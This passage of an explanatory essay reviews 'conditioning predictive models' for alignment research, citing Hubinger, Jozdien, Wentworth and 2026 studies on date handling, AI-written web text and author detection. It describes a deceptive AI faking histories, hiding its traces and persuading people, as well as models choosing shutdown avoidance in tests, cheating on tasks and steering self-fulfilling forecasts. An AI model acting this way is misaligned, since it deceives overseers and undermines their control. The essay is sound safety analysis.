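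Conditioning on events that slow AI development allows a longer horizon. Jermyn's mild example is a US ban on exporting AI chip designs, which would set back manufacturing by a few years. Hubinger and colleagues consider a solar flare, the destruction of chip factories, and even a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. None of these conditions helps against a malign AI that exists before the prediction starts, because it could fake the news of the disaster too. The risk therefore can't fall below the model's prior probability of such an AI, 1 − n. That probability could be high by the time a good enough predictor exists, if only because nobody knows what every laboratory is doing.

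The formula also uses the model's probabilities, not the user's. A model trained to predict international politics better than its user can might assign nuclear war a far lower probability, and a condition that looked safe to the user would then favour manipulation. Training only on older data would lower the floor, because a hidden superintelligence was less plausible then, but it would also leave the model with less training data.

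Another remedy is to split the research into parts and run a separate prediction for each. Suppose a solution has two independent steps, each with a 1% natural chance, and n is 0.99. A single prompt that requires both steps has a natural chance of 0.01%, and the probability of a natural world falls to about 1%. With two separate prompts, each result has about a 50% chance of coming from a natural world, so both do about 25% of the time.

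The risk grows with the number of runs, however. If each run has an independent probability p of producing a deceptive AI's text, Hubinger and colleagues expect the user to encounter such text after roughly 1/p runs. But the runs may not be independent. If the model is sure whether such AIs exist and only the user is uncertain, the runs are either all safe or all unsafe, so extra runs add little danger. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that a manipulator could keep the model uncertain by hiding its traces from the internet, in which case extra runs would add risk again.

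Parallel runs also can't replace research that has to happen in sequence. One could ask for five years of research, put the result into a new prompt as though it existed today, and ask for five more. But five years of research is much less likely to appear overnight than to take five years. Each repetition multiplies c by another small number, while a manipulator can stage the whole series about as easily as the first import. Even if each import had a 10% chance of occurring naturally, the probability of a natural world would follow the middle column of the table, falling from 0.91 after one import to 0.09 after three. Eventually the model might correctly infer that a predictor like itself had written the research, but this helps only if the model expects that predictor to be aligned.

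Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predicting the future is probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but very dangerous if they are likely to. Without a remedy, the method "works only if things were already going to work". The five-year request is less affected by this problem than the textbook request, mainly because it asks for little that the field wouldn't have produced anyway.

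### Conditioning is not intervening

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion in 2022, using the example of a user who asks a model for a 2050 post by johnswentworth, his own username. If the model extrapolates poorly, it repeats what he already thinks. If it extrapolates too well, it may predict that an AI will have taken over by 2050 and produce that AI's imitation of him. Useful answers require a degree of extrapolation between these two, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

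Wentworth contrasts this with actually simulating researchers in a stable environment where no AI can take over. That environment is a counterfactual world, which in his view a prompt can't produce. A prompt is evidence, and the model uses it to revise its estimate of everything that came before, including whether an AI was involved. An intervention would set one fact inside the model and leave that fact's causes unchanged. In the formula, intervening to make the condition true would leave the probability of a natural world at n, however unlikely the condition was. Researchers had made some progress on editing a model's internals in this way, but Wentworth didn't think they could yet specify anything as complicated as a world that solves alignment.

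Even an intervention has to be specified in detail. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to humanity avoiding an AI takeover, and someone sets "no takeover" as a fact. The most likely worlds without a takeover may be ones where an asteroid or a nuclear war ended AI research, and the researchers stopped posting too. Wentworth concludes that imitating people can improve humanity's existing odds only by a limited amount. He still calls it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", and would use it in an emergency, starting with text from the very near future and reading each result before asking for more.

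### Predicting the future or a text about it

These arguments assume that the model treats the date as real. Its training data contains no documents from the future, but it does contain plenty of fiction, parody and speculation set there, so the most likely source of a page dated 2050 may be someone writing today. Hubinger and colleagues thought models of the time mostly predicted present-day text, and they didn't think this was entirely bad, since the present contains fewer dangerous AIs. But a model that predicts only present-day text can't supply work that nobody alive could do, and a prompt that specifies such work again describes something very improbable.

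Their evidence was a few probes of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, it wrote that there was a full solution and began to outline one. They had once used a similar example with a future date, but dropped it after further tests left them unsure that the date had any real effect. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often labeled news articles inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022. Its labels were erratic, though, and it might label an article inauthentic when dated 2050 but authentic when dated 2100. It also labeled a report of snow in New York in July authentic. This evidence is thin, and they claimed only a weak belief that the model treated text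 about the future as fiction.

The effect of the ARC label doesn't contradict Jozdien's view that prompts describing similar worlds would yield similar advice, since a report from a research group is a different source from an unattributed page. The commenter who had questioned Jozdien on this also worried that a superhuman researcher is so far from anything in the training data that the model's output might stop resembling human thought. Jozdien replied that such a large failure would already have shown up in existing models.

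Later work gives some reason to worry about phrasing. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked a small base model for the current year in ten ways, and its answers had a standard deviation of 15 years. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced the spread to zero.

Their main experiment tested whether a model can be made to treat another year as the present. They measured the year a model states when asked, and also the year implied by its grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a future year, "will". The implied year is the first at which present and future forms become more likely than past ones. In one fine-tuned model, an instruction giving the current year produced the correct stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the correct implied year for only 1.7%. The highest implied-year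 accuracy among the larger models they tried was 53.3%, from a model that stated the right year every time. These results suggest that a model can repeat the date in a prompt while still making many of its predictions as if from the present, though verb tense in a short sentence is a narrow test and doesn't show what a model would write in a long document.

Google's Gemini 3 showed disbelief more openly. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The newsletter post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model editing a factual report on recent AI news as if it were "a purely fictional scenario". *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, gives examples of the model reasoning that search results from that year were satire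 or part of a test, though it nearly always reached a sensible answer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind traced this confusion about future dates mostly to fine-tuning, rather than to how any predictor would treat such dates. They measured it with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. The confusion persisted when they fine-tuned a base version of Gemini on another Gemini model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, but not when the answers came from an unrelated model's training data. Removing the examples that mentioned dates made almost no difference, because similar behaviour carried over from the remaining examples.

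Hubinger and colleagues proposed training on text labelled with its date and web address, so that a user could request a page from a reliable site in a future year. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained a model with a label for each year from 1990 to 2019. When they gave it a year and asked it to complete "President … made a speech today", it always chose Obama. They recovered the right presidents by scoring how well each name fitted the year, with equal prior weight on every candidate name. They started from a model trained without dates, so this doesn't show that labels would fail if developers used them from the beginning. However, the training data can't include labels for years that haven't happened.

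The closest thing to a test of the textbook request is a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they measured how surprising descriptions of later events were to the model. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in The Decoder, reports that the chat version, when asked about 2026, described a Europe of railways and a billion inhabitants, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 needed about half that time, so the model was apparently reproducing old futurist writing rather than extrapolating from its own present. It is far smaller than current models, and some later facts leaked into its training data.

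Two benchmarks are closer to the five-year request. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models the earlier papers that a real AI paper drew on most and asked for its title and abstract. GPT-5's answers averaged 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real paper, compared with 4.3 for submitting one of the earlier papers. When models generated a year of research, the results were less varied and less novel than what people published that year.

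Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked language models to predict five ideas that a field would take up over the next three to four months. With the best prompting method, at least one idea from the small model Qwen2.5-7B matched a later paper 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. But the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were also broader, which made them easier to match. Stronger models have since appeared and would probably do better on both tests. But a request for Alignment Forum posts from five years in the future is much harder to meet, because the forecast has to reach several times further ahead and the user can't supply the papers that the future work will build on.

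## Asking for work so good that an AI is its likeliest author

The textbook request is dangerous because an AI might have faked the history behind the book. But an AI can also be a text's likeliest author simply because AIs write a lot and write well. Hubinger and colleagues go beyond Jozdien's post in making this argument, which they illustrate with chess. Suppose a model has to predict an exceptionally strong game. In 1990, the players would most likely have been exceptional people. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer, so an accurate model would predict a computer's moves.

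They expect the same to happen with writing. As AIs publish more, they write a larger share of all text, and as they improve, high quality becomes stronger evidence that an AI was the author. Suppose AIs write one article in a thousand, and an AI's article is ten times as likely as a person's to be outstanding. AIs then write about 1% of outstanding articles. If they write one article in four, they write 77% of the outstanding ones. If their articles are also a hundred times as likely to be outstanding, that share rises to 97%.

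Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting text by people, even very unusual people, is fairly safe, but that predicting text by AIs is not, because some future AIs may be powerful and misaligned. A model can predict text by such an AI if it assigns some probability to the AI being the author, even if it was never trained on such text. A request for work that people are unlikely to produce raises that probability. They therefore expect models to predict text by malign superintelligences before anyone has built one.

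The claim that an AI author would be harmful still needs its own justification. Much of the AI text now online comes from commercial assistants, and a model that imitated one would probably be harmless but not very useful for solving alignment.

Their example came from GPT-3.5. Given the heading "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse. They then added the words "This article was written by", and the model completed them with "an AI writer". They took this as a sign that, by the end of the article, the model predicted an AI was the probable author. When they put the same words directly after the heading, the model gave the name Sophia. The model may have responded to the style of its own article, or such a line may be more common at the end of articles by AIs. They also caution that OpenAI had fine-tuned this version of GPT-3.5, which may have trained it to call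 itself an AI. The example illustrates the argument but is very weak evidence for it.

### How much AI text there is, and whether models recognise it

The argument assumes that AIs write a substantial share of text and that models can distinguish it from human writing. Both assumptions are much easier to defend now than in 2023.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that an AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

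In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, without correcting for detector errors. But many of those pages were old, and among pages published since ChatGPT's release the share was over a third. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite counted about half of new English-language articles as mainly AI-generated, a share that has hardly changed since early 2025.

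The AI-written share is probably lower among the sources a user would want for research. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 1% of .edu pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the most central sites, which many other sites link to, and 27.5% for the least central.

Early language models were poor at recognising AI writing. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs gave models 100 passages, half of them written by people, and asked who had written each. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, no better than guessing, while leading models from 2026 scored above 90%. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on a harder set of passages. After seeing four examples of each kind, GPT-4 reached 85% on the original passages, so it had probably lacked exposure to AI text rather than the ability to recognise it. Pangram, which sells AI detectors, suggested the test and supplied the credits to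 run it.

Academic work confirms the trend, although one of the researchers also works at Pangram. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on 860 documents. Accuracy at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. Fable 5.2 was 97% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas, which may matter more for research. Models tested on stories from after their training did almost as well as on older fiction, so their accuracy didn't come just from memorizing the test material.

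Short texts are harder to attribute. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages and later asked them who had written each one. They attributed at most 7% and 14% of their own messages to an AI. Laubrock also examined six open-weight models. Simple classifiers could separate human from AI text using the models' internal states, even though the models' answers did not. A predictor only has to continue a text, not identify its author, and the continuation could depend on information that the model fails to report. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured lower entropy when models continued their own writing, which suggests that it sometimes does.

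Models may also treat the quality of a text as evidence of who wrote it. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models to pick a text's author from a list of the same ten models. The models did no better than chance. In the test with longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with those two families. But since every candidate was an AI, the experiment can't show whether a model would attribute excellent work to an AI rather than a person.

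### Keeping AI authors out

One remedy is to remove AI-written text before training. Hubinger and colleagues hope the model would then learn that AIs exist but their writing never appears in its training data, and so would never predict AI-written text. Every AI text the filter misses is evidence against that pattern. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. If AIs had written a quarter of a collection, a filter this good would still leave it about 1% AI-written. Mixed authorship is a bigger problem, because when an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas, the same model identified the prose as AI-written only 79% of the time.

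Even a perfect filter for AI-written text might not be enough. Nobody knows how to control what a model infers about the way developers chose its data. A malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wants, and their text would pass the filter because people wrote it.

Training only on older text avoids the need for a detector of AI writing, if the text is dated correctly. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues suggest that a cut-off at the start of 2022 would exclude nearly all AI-written text. The cut-off would also exclude everything people have since learned about alignment, and the model could still infer from earlier discussions that AIs would become authors.

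A much earlier cut-off weakens that inference but has far greater drawbacks. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on a 54-billion-token collection of text from before 1913. That is a small fraction of what a modern model of that size usually gets, and they had to filter the collection extensively to keep later writing out. Like the pre-1931 model that Levine and colleagues built, it learned from text that predates electronic computers, so it would have to reinvent computer science before it could contribute to alignment.

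Developers could instead train on recent data and ask only about the past, for example about a 2020 in which nuclear war halted AI research. But data up to 2022 would show that this war didn't happen, so the model might treat a report of it as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive AI has tampered with the record. An old date may not even lead the model to attribute the text to a person. When Desai and colleagues changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models changed at most four of their verdicts on who wrote the prose, no more than when they repeated the test.

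The remaining option is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues accept that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond the reach of any conceivable human society, because asking for such work almost guarantees an AI author. Careful prompting can at best raise the limit from what a typical person would write to what the best person or group could. They also advise against asking for more than the model can do, since that makes an AI author more likely without improving the work. Developers could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results stop improving.

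This rules out Jozdien's superhuman researcher. More modest requests may not be safe either, because the simulated author depends on who is likely to have written the work. Chess programs can produce any game a grandmaster could. Once AIs routinely do good research, a model asked for good research may simulate an AI author even if plenty of people could have done the work.

### What kind of AI the model predicts

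If developers can't stop the model from predicting an AI author, they can try to make the predicted AI a safe one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts in which every major laboratory builds AI by a method that seems safe, but the user needs to know of such a method. Developers could also change what the model reads about AIs during training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this while studying self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that training text about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in situations such as designing its own successor. The bad action always offered an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how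 often each model chose the bad action. The added accounts, all written by AI, covered situations from the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Situations the accounts covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% accounts of misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% accounts of aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

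Accounts of bad behaviour had a modest effect, and only in the situations they covered. Accounts of good behaviour helped in both sets, and helped much more than removing discussion of AI did. This may be because many of the accounts of good behaviour show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, while the filtered model had read little about AIs facing such choices.

Some of the benefit remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra accounts of misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one, which the simple form of the hypothesis wouldn't predict. The models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation.

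The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* had already argued that later training matters more. Critics had warned that the group's scenarios about dangerous AI might help to create it. The group replies that Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like a robot from science fiction, and that unintended habits such as flattery usually come from what post-training rewarded. It also discusses an experiment in which documents describing Claude as prone to cheating on tasks made Claude cheat more, but even simple further training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

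OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, gives this objection some support. OpenAI trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document led to similar behaviour on most tests, and neither made the model worse than one trained without them. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

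Later training may have overridden the documents, or their influence may never have extended far beyond the situations they describe. OpenAI also left out safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how the documents would interact with it. For the assistants people use today, the objection looks mostly right so far. It is weaker against Jozdien's plan in its pure form, which uses a base model and so has no later training to correct what the model learned about AIs in pretraining.

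None of these experiments tests the original claim that asking for better research makes a model write as a harmful AI, and brief searches found no experiment that does. Tice and colleagues told their models to be AIs. A direct test would instead involve asking a base model for better and better research without stating who the author is, then measuring how often it wrote as an AI and how often as a harmful one.

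### When the predicted AI is the model itself

The likeliest author may be the model making the prediction. This can easily happen, because a program generates long texts by feeding the model's own words back to it. If the model identifies them as its own, whatever it writes next is a correct prediction of what it would write next, so accuracy no longer constrains the output. Hubinger and colleagues would like the model to continue the text as though it had appeared on the internet, but are unsure whether training will produce that behaviour. They expect developers to solve this problem anyway, since a model that only predicts itself is useless.

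A harder problem is the self-fulfilling prediction, in which a model's output changes the events it describes. One example, which Hubinger and colleagues also use, is a stock forecast that investors act on. This is separate from self-fulfilling misalignment, in which training text affects the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a model forecasts a 90% chance that a price will rise, investors buy and the price rises 90% of the time. When it forecasts a 95% chance of a fall, they sell and the price falls 95% of the time. When it gives even odds, nobody reacts and the odds are even. All three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have heard it. But their expected squared errors are 0.09 for the rise, about 0.05 for the fall and 0.25 for even odds. A model that picked the most accurate forecast would therefore cause a fall, because in this example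 selling lowers the price more reliably than buying raises it. Investors would prefer a rise, but each of them is still better off selling after a credible forecast of a fall.

In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jozdien describes two ways a model might resolve this. The first is to sample from its prior over how people react to its output, as GPT-3 seemed to do in preliminary tests. A stronger model might also discard predictions that wouldn't come true and sample from the rest. Jozdien considers this fairly safe if self-fulfilling outcomes aren't too unlikely, because the model still favours ordinary events. The second is to solve directly for a self-consistent answer. Nothing would then keep the model close to ordinary events, so it could choose the crash no matter how rare crashes are.

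On a larger scale, a model that chose predictions for their accuracy would favour predictable worlds, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Users could refuse to act on forecasts that look terrible, but selecting for accuracy would then favour futures that look good but are not.

As a remedy, Jozdien discusses a counterfactual oracle, a model that developers score only on text its predictions could not have influenced, such as text that already exists. A model that allowed for its own influence would predict such text badly, so training should remove the habit. Hubinger and colleagues are less confident that training on past text has this effect. The remedy has a serious gap, because a model that allows for its influence only when it has some would score just as well on old text as the model developers want, and might start steering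 events after release.

The remedy also rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's own output, and therefore much of the training behind current assistants. It may also make the model worse at predicting any future in which many people use it. That future isn't far off, since Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of US adults already use chatbots.

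A prompt might achieve something similar if people committed in advance to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, and then wrote in the prompt that this number had come up. Without the commitment, a world where people ignore a powerful predictor would be strange enough to suggest that a deceptive AI had taken over. But such an AI could also have tampered with the generator. And other AIs might work out what the model would have said and act on it, so its prediction would still affect the world. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably must contain no powerful AIs, not even aligned ones. Such a world becomes less plausible as AI spreads, which brings back the problem with the textbook request.
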